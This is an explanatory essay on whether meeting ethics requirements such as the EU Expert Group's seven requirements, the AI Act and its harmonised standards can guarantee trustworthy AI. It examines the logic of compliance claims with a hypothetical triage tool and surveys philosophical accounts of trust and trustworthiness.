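# Whether Compliance with Ethics Requirements Can Guarantee Trustworthy AI

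## The lists of requirements and what their authors claimed for them

Trustworthy AI is a policy term for artificial intelligence that deserves people's trust. Since about 2019, governments, standards bodies and companies have tried to define what makes a system trustworthy, and most have done so by listing requirements. Nearly all the lists include human oversight, robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability, under slightly different headings. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted a list in 2019, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published another in 2023. The European Union went further and wrote much of its list into law.

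A company might build software that screens job applicants, find that it meets every item on a list of this kind, and announce that the software is trustworthy. Whether that conclusion follows depends first on what the words mean.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

Trust is an attitude in which one party, the trustor, counts on another, the trustee, to do something and stands to lose if the trustee fails. Trustworthiness is deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it. People can trust a swindler or distrust an honest stranger, so a survey in which most people trust an AI product is weak evidence that the product deserves their trust. Philosophers disagree about what trustworthiness is, and some doubt that a machine can have it.

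Reliance involves less than trust. Someone who relies on a thing counts on it to behave in a certain way, but doesn't think it owes this to anyone. For example, a tenant relies on the boiler to come on at six. If it stays cold, the tenant may get angry at the boiler, but the landlord, who promised to have it serviced, is the one who has let the tenant down.

A requirement is a general demand on an AI system or its maker, such as "be fair" or "allow human oversight". Nobody can check such a demand directly, so assessors use criteria, which are checkable statements meant to stand for the requirement, such as a limit on an error rate. An assessment is a procedure for checking whether the criteria are met. Compliance is meeting the requirements that apply. Passing an assessment is evidence of compliance, roughly as passing a driving test is evidence that someone can drive.

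### The Expert Group's guidelines

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published a draft of its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the Commission's summary web page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

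The guidelines run from the abstract to the concrete. At the top stand three components: trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, where robustness covers the social setting as well as the technology. For the ethical component the group drew four principles from fundamental rights. They are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people should be able to find out what a system is for and how it reaches its results. From the principles the group derived seven requirements:

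- Human agency and oversight. People should be able to make informed decisions, and someone should be in a position to supervise the system or overrule it.
- Technical robustness and safety. The system should be secure, accurate and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance, which takes in the quality of the data and who may get at it.
- Transparency. People should know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and should get explanations suited to them.
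- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including access for people with disabilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being. The group had future generations and other living beings in view here, as well as users.
- Accountability, meaning that outsiders can audit the system and that people whom it harms can obtain redress.

The requirements came with an assessment list, a set of questions for organisations to ask themselves. The group tested it from June to December 2019 through a survey, in-depth interviews and an online forum. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) reports that more than 350 stakeholders took part. The group presented the revised list, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. Developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) fill it in themselves, on paper or in a web tool, and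 need no outside examiner.

### What the group claimed

The group called each of the three components (lawful, ethical and robust) "necessary but not sufficient" for trustworthy AI. In the group's view, a system that lacks any one of them cannot be trustworthy, and a system that has one may still be untrustworthy.

Being lawful, ethical and robust could together be sufficient to make a system trustworthy, even though none of the three is sufficient alone. The group did not claim that they are jointly sufficient, and it said in a footnote that further conditions might be necessary or might become so.

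The group added in the footnote that further conditions might turn up later, so it is hard to read its three components of trustworthy AI (lawfulness, ethics and robustness) as a definition. Under a definition, anything with all three would be trustworthy, just as any closed figure with three straight sides is a triangle, and there would be no further conditions to find.

Even if the three components were sufficient together, a completed checklist would not show that a system has them. The guidelines deal mainly with the second and third. The group took existing law as given and did not set out to explain it, and it warned that completing the assessment list is not evidence of legal compliance. An organisation could answer every question in good faith and still be breaking data protection law, in which case its system would lack the first component. The group also said that the list "will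 never be exhaustive" and told readers not to treat trustworthy AI as a matter of ticking boxes.

The Commission's summary, which presents the seven requirements as ones that systems should meet "in order to be deemed trustworthy", is slightly stronger than the document. Like the document, it strictly states only a necessary condition, but a hurried reader will take it to mean that any system meeting all seven will be deemed trustworthy. The word "deemed" also shifts the subject from what a system is to how others classify it. The European Commission was more modest on its page about ALTAI, where it wrote that the list "will help to ensure" that users benefit without unnecessary risk.

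### From guidelines to law

The Commission proposed a binding regulation in 2021, and the EU published the final version, the AI Act, in July 2024. In *Recital 7* (European Commission), one of the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons, they wrote that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. In *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), they described the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" intended "to help ensure" that AI is trustworthy. The legislators kept the group's hedge but blurred its distinction between principles and requirements.

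The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and barely regulates most systems. High-risk systems fall in between and matter most for the question of compliance. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU law already regulates, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party check. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's third annex. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introductory page for the public, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of the first kind, and software that sorts CVs or scores loan applicants as examples of the second.

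The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must run a risk management process, govern the quality of its data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must give deployers the information they need, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how the organisation works. The provider must put the AI system through a conformity assessment before selling it and keep monitoring it afterwards.

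Most of the Expert Group's requirements are recognisable in the binding rules for high-risk systems. Oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency keep roughly the same names. Fairness appears mainly as a duty to look for and correct bias in the data, and accountability as requirements for logs, documents and procedures. Societal and environmental well-being has no direct counterpart, and the legislators left environmental sustainability largely to voluntary codes of conduct. A system could therefore satisfy all the high-risk rules and neglect one of the group's seven requirements.

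The aim also changed. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar who had coordinated the Expert Group's work, calls the Act product safety legislation "at heart" (Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the law). It treats AI systems as products and sets common European rules to make them safe. The recitals support this reading. The legislators wrote that the requirements should ensure that high-risk systems "do not pose unacceptable risks" to important public interests (reprinted in *CHAPTER III*, by the law firm Hannes Snellman). That is a reasonable goal for a product law, but a lower one than trustworthiness, because a system can pose no unacceptable risk to the public interest and still not deserve trust.

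### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Legal requirements such as "suitable accuracy" are too general for an engineer to work from. The EU usually addresses this with harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a law. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten areas, which are listed in its *General FAQ* on standards and closely match the duties of providers. A joint committee of experts from industry, research and society drafts the standards, and Commission officials attend only as observers.

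When CEN and CENELEC publish a finished standard, the European Commission reviews it against the Act. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The presumption of conformity applies only once the standard is cited. Authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must disprove conformity.

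The rule gives a provider only a presumption, which an authority with good enough evidence can rebut. The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. A provider who follows the standard may claim to meet the legal requirement, but the rule gives no grounds for concluding that the system deserves trust.

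Other documents carry no presumption of conformity. The Commission has endorsed a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Companies may rely on it to show that they meet their duties, but it does not give them the presumption. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, does not either. The Commission judged that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the Act requires, and asked for a new European standard. A company that truthfully advertises itself as "certified" may therefore be certified to a standard that does not match the law its customers have in mind.

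### A delayed timetable

The standards came late. CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to deliver, missed that date, received an extension to August 2025, and missed that as well, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, with nothing official for providers to follow. The legislators responded with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They gave the missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as their reasons for postponement. The main dates are now these:

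| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, but not those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring |
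| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under existing EU safety law |

The change extended the deadlines by sixteen months for the listed uses and twelve months for the products. Sources differ on when the legislators adopted it. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026, which is probably a slip for 29 June. The regulation itself dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June, with signature on 8 July, publication on 24 July and entry into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) confirms the June vote (423 in favour, 57 against, 174 abstentions), and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, confirms the date of signature.

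CEN and CENELEC published a first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in October 2026. The others were still in preparation later that month. The new standard brings the presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal.

The amended Act also lets a provider keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new requirements if it lawfully put at least one unit of the same type and model on the market before the relevant date. This exemption holds as long as the design does not change significantly, and it ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. If two hiring tools have the same design and the same faults, but one launches in November 2027 and the other in January 2028, only the second must meet the high-risk requirements. The first also complies with the Act's high-risk rules, but only because none of those requirements applies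 to it. A claim that a system is compliant is therefore unclear unless it specifies which requirements the system had to meet.

For now, no provider has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, so there is no record of how systems behave after passing them as binding rules. Evidence about the value of compliance has to come from other sources.

### Who treats compliance as a guarantee?

Neither the Expert Group, as its disclaimers make clear, nor the legislators claimed that compliance guarantees trustworthy AI. Article 82 of the AI Act covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. If a national authority finds that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements and still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must order the company responsible to remove the risk. The company must then correct every such system that it has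 made available in the EU. Legislators who believed that compliance guaranteed safety would not have needed this article, although similar clauses are common in EU product law and so this one does not show a particular doubt about AI.

The strongest language comes from the European Commission's public relations. On its introductory page, the Commission writes that the AI Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer", and that the Act and its companion measures "guarantee safety, fundamental rights and human-centric AI". These sentences describe a whole policy package, which includes computing centres for start-ups, and may mean little more than that Europeans now have legal protection. Still, a citizen who reads the page but not Article 82 will believe roughly what the Expert Group declined to assert.

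Few people explicitly argue that compliance guarantees trustworthiness. More often, people act as if it does. A hospital buys a diagnostic tool because the paperwork is in order, or an employer answers a complaint about its hiring software by pointing to the assessment. Both would be right to stop there if compliance did guarantee trustworthiness. But if compliance is only evidence, a rejected applicant who learns that the software passed can still ask how strong that evidence is and who is responsible when it misleads.

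## What a guarantee would require: the argument in four premises

"This system is trustworthy" follows from "this system passed" only if several other claims are also true. People who rely on assessments rarely write these claims down. Two terms from logic make them easier to state.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition must hold for a result to hold, and a sufficient condition ensures the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of a locked front door. If nobody can open the door without either force or the key, then using the key is necessary for opening it without force.

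Suppose the door has a second lock with its own key. Turning each key is now necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. If nothing else holds the door shut, the two are jointly sufficient, meaning that anyone who turns both keys can open it. If someone inside has put the chain on, both keys are still necessary, but they are no longer jointly sufficient, because the chain stops the door from opening far enough to let a visitor in.

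The same holds for a list of requirements. Write T for "the system is trustworthy" and R1 to R7 for "it meets requirement 1" and so on. To call each requirement necessary is to say:

*If T, then R1 and R2 and … and R7.*

To call them jointly sufficient is to say the converse:

*If R1 and R2 and … and R7, then T.*

Even if every ethics requirement is necessary for trustworthy AI, it does not follow by logic alone that meeting them all is sufficient. Adding an eighth necessary condition, or many more, does not change this. The conclusion needs the further premise that nothing else is required.

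A list of necessary conditions is still useful because it gives a buyer conclusive grounds for rejecting a system. If fairness is necessary for trustworthiness, an unfair system is not trustworthy. The Expert Group offered such grounds for rejecting a system, but no equally conclusive grounds for accepting one.

### The argument from compliance

The reasoning from a passed assessment to a trustworthy system takes four premises:

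1. **Completeness.** Whatever meets every requirement on the list is trustworthy.
2. **Specification.** Whatever meets the criteria meets the requirements.
3. **Verification.** Whatever passes the assessment meets the criteria.
4. **Transfer.** What met the criteria when assessors examined it still meets them where and when people use it.

Together, the four premises imply that any system that has passed the assessment is trustworthy in use. Such a system met the criteria when it was assessed (verification), and it also meets them now, where people use it (transfer). It therefore meets the requirements (specification), and so it is trustworthy (completeness).

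The argument is logically valid, so if all four premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Anyone who denies that passing guarantees trustworthiness must reject at least one premise, and should be able to say which. Rejecting a premise does not show that a particular system is bad, because a careless assessor may pass an excellent system. In that case the conclusion is true even though the argument for it has failed.

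Completeness concerns what makes a system trustworthy, while verification concerns how anyone can tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the sentence "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar." This could be true because Lambert's contributions make every seminar good, so his presence is the reason why it was good. It could also be true because Lambert sits silently at the back but is good at choosing seminars, so his presence is only a reason for thinking that it was good. Passing an assessment is like the silent Lambert's presence. Preparing for the assessment may improve a system, but the pass itself is only evidence, and its value depends on how well the assessors identify good systems. If systems can pass for reasons unrelated to trustworthiness, a pass is no longer evidence of it.

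### A triage tool that passed

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a triage tool, software that ranks emergency department patients by urgency. The tool reads each patient's age, pulse, blood pressure and a short note from a nurse, but it makes no diagnosis. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes systems of this kind among its high-risk examples, so the stakes are realistic. An outside firm has assessed the tool against all seven of the Expert Group's requirements and it has passed, but any of the four premises could still fail for it.

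Completeness fails if the tool meets all seven requirements and still does not deserve trust. Suppose the hospital pays the supplier a fee for each patient admitted, and doctors are more likely to admit patients whom the tool ranks as urgent. The rankings are accurate and even-handed, and the hospital discloses the fee to anyone who asks. A patient could still reasonably withhold trust, because the supplier would gain from inflating the rankings and might start doing so in the next update.

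Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, describe a similar case, in which a health insurer uses a certified system to predict customers' illnesses and raise their premiums. They argue that a customer could justifiably distrust the system because the insurer has a motive to overestimate risks, even if it doesn't do so. They add that the customer may have too little insight into the scoring, or may believe that no machine should make such a decision. Insight and human control are close to items already on the Expert Group's list, so the profit motive is the better counterexample to the list's completeness.

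Specification fails if the tool meets the criteria but not the requirement they stand for. For fairness, the assessors demanded that the share of missed emergencies differ by no more than two percentage points between men and women, and between age groups. The tool satisfies this, but nurses write shorter notes about patients who speak little of the local language, and the tool ranks those patients too low. No criterion compares patients by language, so the tool meets every fairness criterion even though it is unfair.

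For an example of failed verification, suppose the safety criterion allows the tool to miss at most 2% of emergencies, but it actually misses 3%. The assessors test it on 200 past emergencies and will pass it if it misses four or fewer. The tool passes by luck, which would happen about 28% of the time with that miss rate.

Transfer can fail even if the assessors make no mistake. Suppose the tool met the criteria when they examined it in spring. In November the hospital installs new records software, which leaves the pulse field empty whenever a nurse takes the pulse by hand. The tool treats an empty field as a normal pulse, so it starts missing emergencies that it would have caught in spring.

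A defender can repair some of these failures, but the repair often weakens another premise. Reading "accountability" broadly enough to cover the supplier's fee would repair the completeness premise, but the assessors would then need criteria for conflicts of interest, which makes the specification premise harder to defend. Adding a fairness criterion for every language group would bring the criteria closer to real fairness, but the hospital may have records of only a dozen emergencies among speakers of some languages, too few to measure a miss rate. The premises therefore need to be tested together, with each requirement read the same way throughout. Otherwise, a supplier could use a broad idea of fairness to defend the list and a narrow one to defend the test, without showing that the premises all hold under the same idea.

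### Three senses of "guarantee"

How much these failures matter depends on what someone means by saying that compliance guarantees trustworthiness.

In the strictest sense, a guarantee is logical entailment, meaning that no system could meet the requirements without being trustworthy. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, even an imagined one, as long as it is possible. The triage tool and the insurer's scoring system are therefore enough to refute it. Article 82, which covers compliant systems that are still dangerous, shows that the EU's legislators did not claim entailment.

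The law offers a rebuttable presumption of conformity, which is weaker than a guarantee. Courts presume that a defendant is innocent without claiming that most defendants are. Similarly, an authority learns nothing about a product by presuming that it conforms.

Official advice can blur this. The European Union's page *Conformity assessment* tells businesses that following harmonised standards "will ensure" that products are in line with EU rules, and that this is what "presumption of conformity" means. KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, is more careful. Its *Presumption of conformity* warns that a standard may leave out necessary aspects even if the Official Journal cites it, and advises users to check how much the standard covers.

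The distinction now has practical effect for AI. EN 18286, the quality management standard, became applicable on 14 October 2026 after the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the triage supplier follows the standard, authorities must presume that the supplier's quality management meets the legal requirements it covers, but that presumption does not extend to how many emergencies the tool misses.

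In everyday speech, a guarantee often means only a high probability, as when someone guarantees that a friend will enjoy a film. This is the most promising sense for a defender of compliance, because a few counterexamples don't refute a claim about what usually happens. But the argument has four premises, and doubts about each add to the doubt about its conclusion.

Suppose that for the triage tool each link holds with probability 0.9, given that the ones before it hold. That is, there is a 0.9 chance that a tool that passed really met the criteria, a 0.9 chance that it still meets them if it did, and so on up to trustworthiness. The chance that all four hold is:

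*0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66*

The 0.9 is only an illustration, but few people would call a tool guaranteed on a two-in-three chance. For all four links to hold with probability 0.9, each would need about 0.974, and for 0.99 each would need about 0.9975. Making one link certain, as a perfect assessor would do for verification, raises the total only to 0.73.

These figures apply to the steps for one tool, not to the general premises. Completeness, as a general claim, is false if even one untrustworthy system meets every requirement. The step from "meets the requirements" to "is trustworthy" may still be likely to hold for this tool.

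The figure of 0.66 is a floor under the probability that the tool is trustworthy. If all four links hold, it is trustworthy, but it may also be trustworthy when a link has broken. The assessors might have set a limit of 2% on missed emergencies when 2.5% would have been safe enough, and a tool that misses 2.3% might have slipped through. It doesn't meet the criterion, but it may well meet the requirement. If q is the chance that the tool is trustworthy when at least one link has failed, then:

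*P(trustworthy) = 0.66 + 0.34 × q*

The probability is 0.66 if q is zero and about 0.83 if q is one half. The assessment alone does not determine q, which also depends on other facts about the tool, such as whether it has worked well elsewhere for years. If every requirement on the list really is necessary, a tool that fails one cannot be trustworthy, so such tools add nothing to q. In that case, q can be above zero only because some tools, like the one that misses 2.3%, fall short of a criterion but still meet the requirement.

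The calculation also depends on measuring each link's success rate only among tools for which the earlier links hold. If we know only that each link fails for 10% of all tools, we can't tell how often the same tools fail at several links. All four links could then hold for anywhere from 60% of tools, if no tool fails at more than one link, to 90%, if the same tools fail at every link. A supplier who quotes a separate success rate for each stage therefore leaves the overall rate uncertain within a wide range.

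### Is the target a straw man?

A defender of requirements may object that nobody claims a guarantee, so refuting one is wasted effort. There is much truth in this. The Expert Group disclaimed any guarantee, and even the critics are tentative about who believes in one. Paaßen and colleagues write that the "implicit assumption appears to be" that people will trust a system once its makers have completed the checklist. They add "if this is indeed the view implicitly held", and they quote nobody who states it. They object that the checklist approach skips the questions of whether people will in fact trust a compliant system and whether they should.

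Official statements come closer to the claim than the careful documents do. The European Commission wrote in *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), its press release for the proposed AI Act, that the new rules and a plan agreed with member states "will guarantee the safety and fundamental rights of people and businesses". It published this in April, before the legislators had settled the requirements and before any harmonised standard existed to check a system against. The kindest reading is that "guarantee" has a legal meaning here, as when a constitution guarantees free speech without ensuring that nobody is ever silenced, but most patients in an emergency department will not read it that way.

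The European Commission makes a similar promise to suppliers in its FAQ on standards, where it writes that harmonised standards "foster trust and market acceptance" and let developers be competitive while "ensuring their solutions meet the highest safety standards". The Commission also reminds readers on the same page that authorities may disprove conformity, but a supplier is more likely to quote the promise in a brochure.

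Researchers can make the same mistake. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, a survey of 183 publications, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) introduce six requirements that systems "must fulfill to be considered trustworthy", which makes them necessary conditions. Their introduction also describes the Commission's assessment list as a way for organisations to "self-assess the trustworthiness" of their AI with a checklist. A checklist of necessary conditions can show that a system is untrustworthy, but it can establish that a system is trustworthy only if the list is also complete. Kowald and colleagues discuss unsolved problems with all six requirements, so they clearly don't believe that meeting them guarantees trustworthiness. If they can still make this mistake, a reader who knows less could easily make it too.

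Labels and certificates can lead people to infer that a system is trustworthy even when every word on them is true. People use a certificate to avoid reading the file behind it. If the triage supplier prints "assessed against all seven requirements for trustworthy AI" on its brochure, it hopes the hospital will conclude that the tool is trustworthy. The assessment shows only that one firm, on one occasion, found no failure, which would persuade few hospitals to buy the tool. Philosophers of language call what a speaker conveys without stating it an implicature, and the speaker can always deny having said it.

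So the objection works against anyone who accuses the Expert Group or the legislators of believing that compliance entails trustworthiness. It does not help a supplier who wants hospitals to accept a pass as proof that a system is trustworthy. The supplier may claim instead that trustworthiness is "very likely" rather than "guaranteed", but inferring even that from the pass alone relies on the same four premises, and the hospital can fairly ask how likely each one is to be true.

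## What trustworthiness is and whether an AI system can have it

The completeness premise is that anything that meets every requirement on the list is trustworthy. Judging it requires some idea of what trustworthiness is. Philosophers have offered several accounts, and engineers have their own definition. On some philosophical accounts, no list could make an AI system trustworthy, because a machine is the wrong sort of thing to trust. On the engineers' definition, a good assessment comes close to settling whether a system is trustworthy.

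Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else. One common test is how people may fairly react when things go wrong. Ryan (2020) points out in *In AI We Trust* that people may be disappointed when a lift is out of order, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by it. Feeling betrayed is reasonable when a friend passes on a secret. A good account of trustworthiness should explain what people may ask of a friend but not of a lift.

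### Goodwill

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), started from the fact that people can't look after everything they care about. She could not guard her stamp collection all day or take her rubber tree on her travels, so she had to leave them with others, presumably people she trusted. In her lectures *Trust*, she wrote that trusting people involves a belief, usually implicit, in their goodwill and competence. On this account, a trustworthy person reliably does what she has undertaken to do, out of goodwill towards whoever is counting on her. Karen Jones added in 1996 that a trustworthy person should be "directly and favourably moved by the thought that we are counting on her" (quoted in Ryan). Goodwill has to be a leading motive, though not necessarily the only one.

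Nancy Potter, who sees trustworthiness as a virtue of character, described a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but he isn't trustworthy. An inspector checking his pay and promotion records would find nothing wrong, so compliance isn't sufficient for trustworthiness on the goodwill account, even for people. Likewise, a supplier that makes its triage tool fair only to avoid fines isn't trustworthy. The tool itself bears nobody goodwill or ill will, so on this account no assessment could show it to be trustworthy, however well it ranked patients.

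Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, object that this is too human-centred. They argue that people sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that the answer can be yes or no even though no car has goodwill. They also quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's observation that we often trust people without knowing much about their psychology. Blackburn's point has some force, since surgical patients trust an anaesthetist whose feelings they know nothing about. The car example is weaker because it supports the objection only if people who call a car trustworthy mean more than that it is reliable, and the goodwill theorist would deny that they do.

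### Commitments

Katherine Hawley's account of trustworthiness leaves out motives. As Simion and Kelp present it, trustworthy people avoid unfulfilled commitments by taking care over what they promise and then doing it. In *Trustworthy AI*, a later reply to their critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) retell her example of a colleague called John, who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can reasonably predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but they aren't entitled to expect it of him, as a boss is entitled to expect staff to turn up on time, because John never committed to feeding anyone. Potter's employer could count as trustworthy on this account, provided he keeps every commitment to his staff.

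A machine doesn't promise anything, and Simion and Kelp think its designers' intentions for how it should work can't stand in for commitments. Suppose software for diagnosing cancer has a flaw in its design plan, so that it can't recognise the most ordinary tumours. If its commitments come only from the design, it fulfils them all and is just as trustworthy as a rival that finds those tumours. Simion and Kelp call this the problem of bad design. They add a case of bad commitments, in which the design includes a line that makes the software crash whenever it meets an ordinary tumour, so the software is working as designed when it crashes.

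Hawley addresses people who commit to too little by arguing that anyone who takes up a role, such as that of a doctor, commits to taking on the further commitments that go with it. For software, the role would have to be a kind of product, such as "cancer diagnostic AI". Simion and Kelp reply that general kinds of product, unlike particular products, have no design plans from which these further commitments could come.

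Simion and Kelp also imagine a self-driving car that makes no commitments, even when a passenger tells it to drive to City Hall. On Hawley's account, this car would be trustworthy because it has no commitments to break. They think a car that accepts the trip and sometimes fails is more trustworthy.

Most of these difficulties shrink if the supplier makes the commitments. A company that sells software as a cancer detector has told hospitals that the software detects cancer, regardless of what its engineers wrote in the design plan, and it breaks its word if the software misses ordinary tumours. But then only the company can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, because the software is just what its promises are about.

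On this account, compliance would be sufficient for trustworthiness if the requirements covered every commitment. They may not, because a supplier often promises a particular customer things that no general list contains, such as a repair within the hour. A supplier can also commit to less. The triage supplier could write in the manual that the tool is unsuitable for children, people over 80 and anyone who doesn't speak the local language. It would then keep its commitments, but the tool would be of little use to an emergency department.

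### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp replace commitments with obligations. In their view, a trustworthy person is strongly disposed to meet her obligations, and a trustworthy AI system is strongly disposed to meet the obligations that come from its function. A disposition is a standing tendency, like the fragility of a glass, which the glass has even if nobody ever drops it.

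They build the definition in steps. A system is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its obligations to perform that task. The closer it comes to this maximum, the more trustworthy it is with regard to the task. Write D(x, φ) for how close system x comes on task φ. Their condition for calling a system trustworthy outright is then roughly:

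*"x is trustworthy" is true in context c if and only if D(x, φ) is above the threshold set by c for every task φ that matters in c.*

The context is the conversation in which someone calls the system trustworthy, and it determines which tasks matter and how strong the disposition has to be. If someone calls Ann a trustworthy physician, the tasks include diagnosing illnesses and prescribing drugs. The speakers' interests also matter, so Ann's patients may have different tasks in mind than people with a stake in the hospital do.

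Suppose the triage tool misses 2% of emergencies in a hospital whose nurses miss 5% without it. A manager who compares the two figures may be right to call the tool trustworthy. The father of a feverish baby may also be right to say it isn't, because he needs more than an improvement on the nurses' rate. They don't contradict each other because they are applying different standards, just as a man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. But both may read the supplier's brochure, and if it calls the tool "trustworthy", that claim could be true as the manager understands it and false as the father does.

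Simion and Kelp distinguish design functions, which come from what the designer intended, from etiological functions, which come from a history of success. Hearts have the etiological function of pumping blood because pumping blood benefited our ancestors, which helps explain why hearts still exist. A knife has both kinds of function, since its maker meant it to cut and people keep making knives because they cut. When the two kinds conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function, which resolves the bad-design case. People keep making diagnostic software because it finds tumours, so software that can't find ordinary ones fails an obligation even if it does everything its designers intended.

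A product that is the first of its kind has no such history, so all its obligations come from its design. The problem of bad design therefore arises again for exactly the systems that buyers know least about.

If Simion and Kelp are right, a machine can qualify as trustworthy. Complying with a list of ethics requirements would be enough for trustworthiness if the list covered every obligation that comes from the system's function and the criteria were as strict as the context demands. Simion and Kelp object that existing lists lack a rationale, and they think a system's function can provide one.

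### Systems that work well against their users

The *Asian Journal of Philosophy* published responses to Simion and Kelp by J. Adam Carter, Dong-yong Choi, Rune Nyrup and Fei Song. Nyrup's objection concerns systems that reliably serve a function contrary to the interests of the people who trust them. YouTube's recommender, the software that suggests which video to watch next, has the function of keeping people watching. It could do this very well while promoting conspiracy theories. It would then meet every obligation its function gives it, so Simion and Kelp seem to have to call it maximally trustworthy.

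Carter uses the same example to pose a dilemma. Some systems, such as tumour detectors, have the function of representing the world accurately. If only functions of this sort create the relevant obligations, the recommender doesn't qualify as trustworthy, but neither does AlphaCode, whose function is to write useful code and which Carter sees no reason to exclude. If other functions also create these obligations, the recommender gets the highest rating for trustworthiness.

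Kelp and Simion reply that all functions count. They accept that the recommender is therefore trustworthy at keeping people watching, though not at preventing conspiracy theories, which isn't part of its function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing when his boss orders one. His act is abhorrent, but they still consider him a trustworthy gang member. Moral norms may give people reason to use the recommender cautiously, modify it or avoid it, but Kelp and Simion hold that these norms don't affect how trustworthy it is.

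The reply is consistent, but the account is still far from what people want when they ask for trustworthy AI. The gang member is trustworthy to his boss, but that sense of the word is of no use to his victims. A mother who asks whether the recommender is trustworthy already knows that it will hold her son's attention. She wants to know whether she can leave him alone with it.

Simion and Kelp's contextual threshold might have helped them here. They let the speakers' interests determine which tasks matter, and the mother's interests could make avoiding conspiracy theories one of those tasks. The recommender has no disposition to avoid them, so she could truly say that it is not trustworthy. But then, if somebody wanted a kettle to make toast, the kettle would not be trustworthy either.

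If Kelp and Simion are right, a system can be trustworthy as the kind of system it is without meeting any ethics requirement that its function doesn't call for. An assessor who worked through the Expert Group's list would then often be measuring something other than trustworthiness.

Nyrup also ties trustworthiness to obligations, but derives them from the norms that should govern the social practices in which the system takes part. These are roughly the norms that would best help a practice serve its social purpose. This account deals better with the triage tool that is unfair to patients who speak little of the local language. Triage exists to put the sickest people first, whatever language they speak, so the tool breaks an obligation even if its designers cared only about average accuracy.

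Kelp and Simion answer that recommending watchable videos may be a social purpose, in which case the recommender does nothing wrong by Nyrup's account either. Nyrup grants that practices can serve unjust ends, and suggests defining a practice as something that benefits everyone or lets people hold one another to account. But if the recommender's activity isn't a practice by that definition, the recommender has no norms to break. Kelp and Simion also find it absurd that factory machines should have moral obligations merely because they took over human jobs. The idea sounds less absurd if "the welding robot ought not to injure the person next to it" is shorthand for what the factory owes that person.

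On Nyrup's account, compliance would suffice for trustworthiness only if the list contained the norms that *should* govern the practice. A committee's vote to adopt a list doesn't make its norms the right ones.

### Whether a function can create an obligation

In *The Trustworthiness of AI* (2023), Choi questions whether having a function obliges a thing to perform it. In Choi's thought experiment, a bioengineer creates a human being whose mind is set on navigating vehicles. Her maker intended her to navigate, and she survives because she does it well, but she has no obligation to do it. Choi sees no reason to think differently about a car's navigation software.

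Kelp and Simion reply that functional norms are conditional. A satnav that nobody installs violates no norm, because it ought to guide drivers only when it functions normally in normal conditions. This reply limits when the obligation applies but doesn't explain where it comes from. The bioengineered navigator has no obligation to navigate, even if she too is functioning normally in normal conditions.

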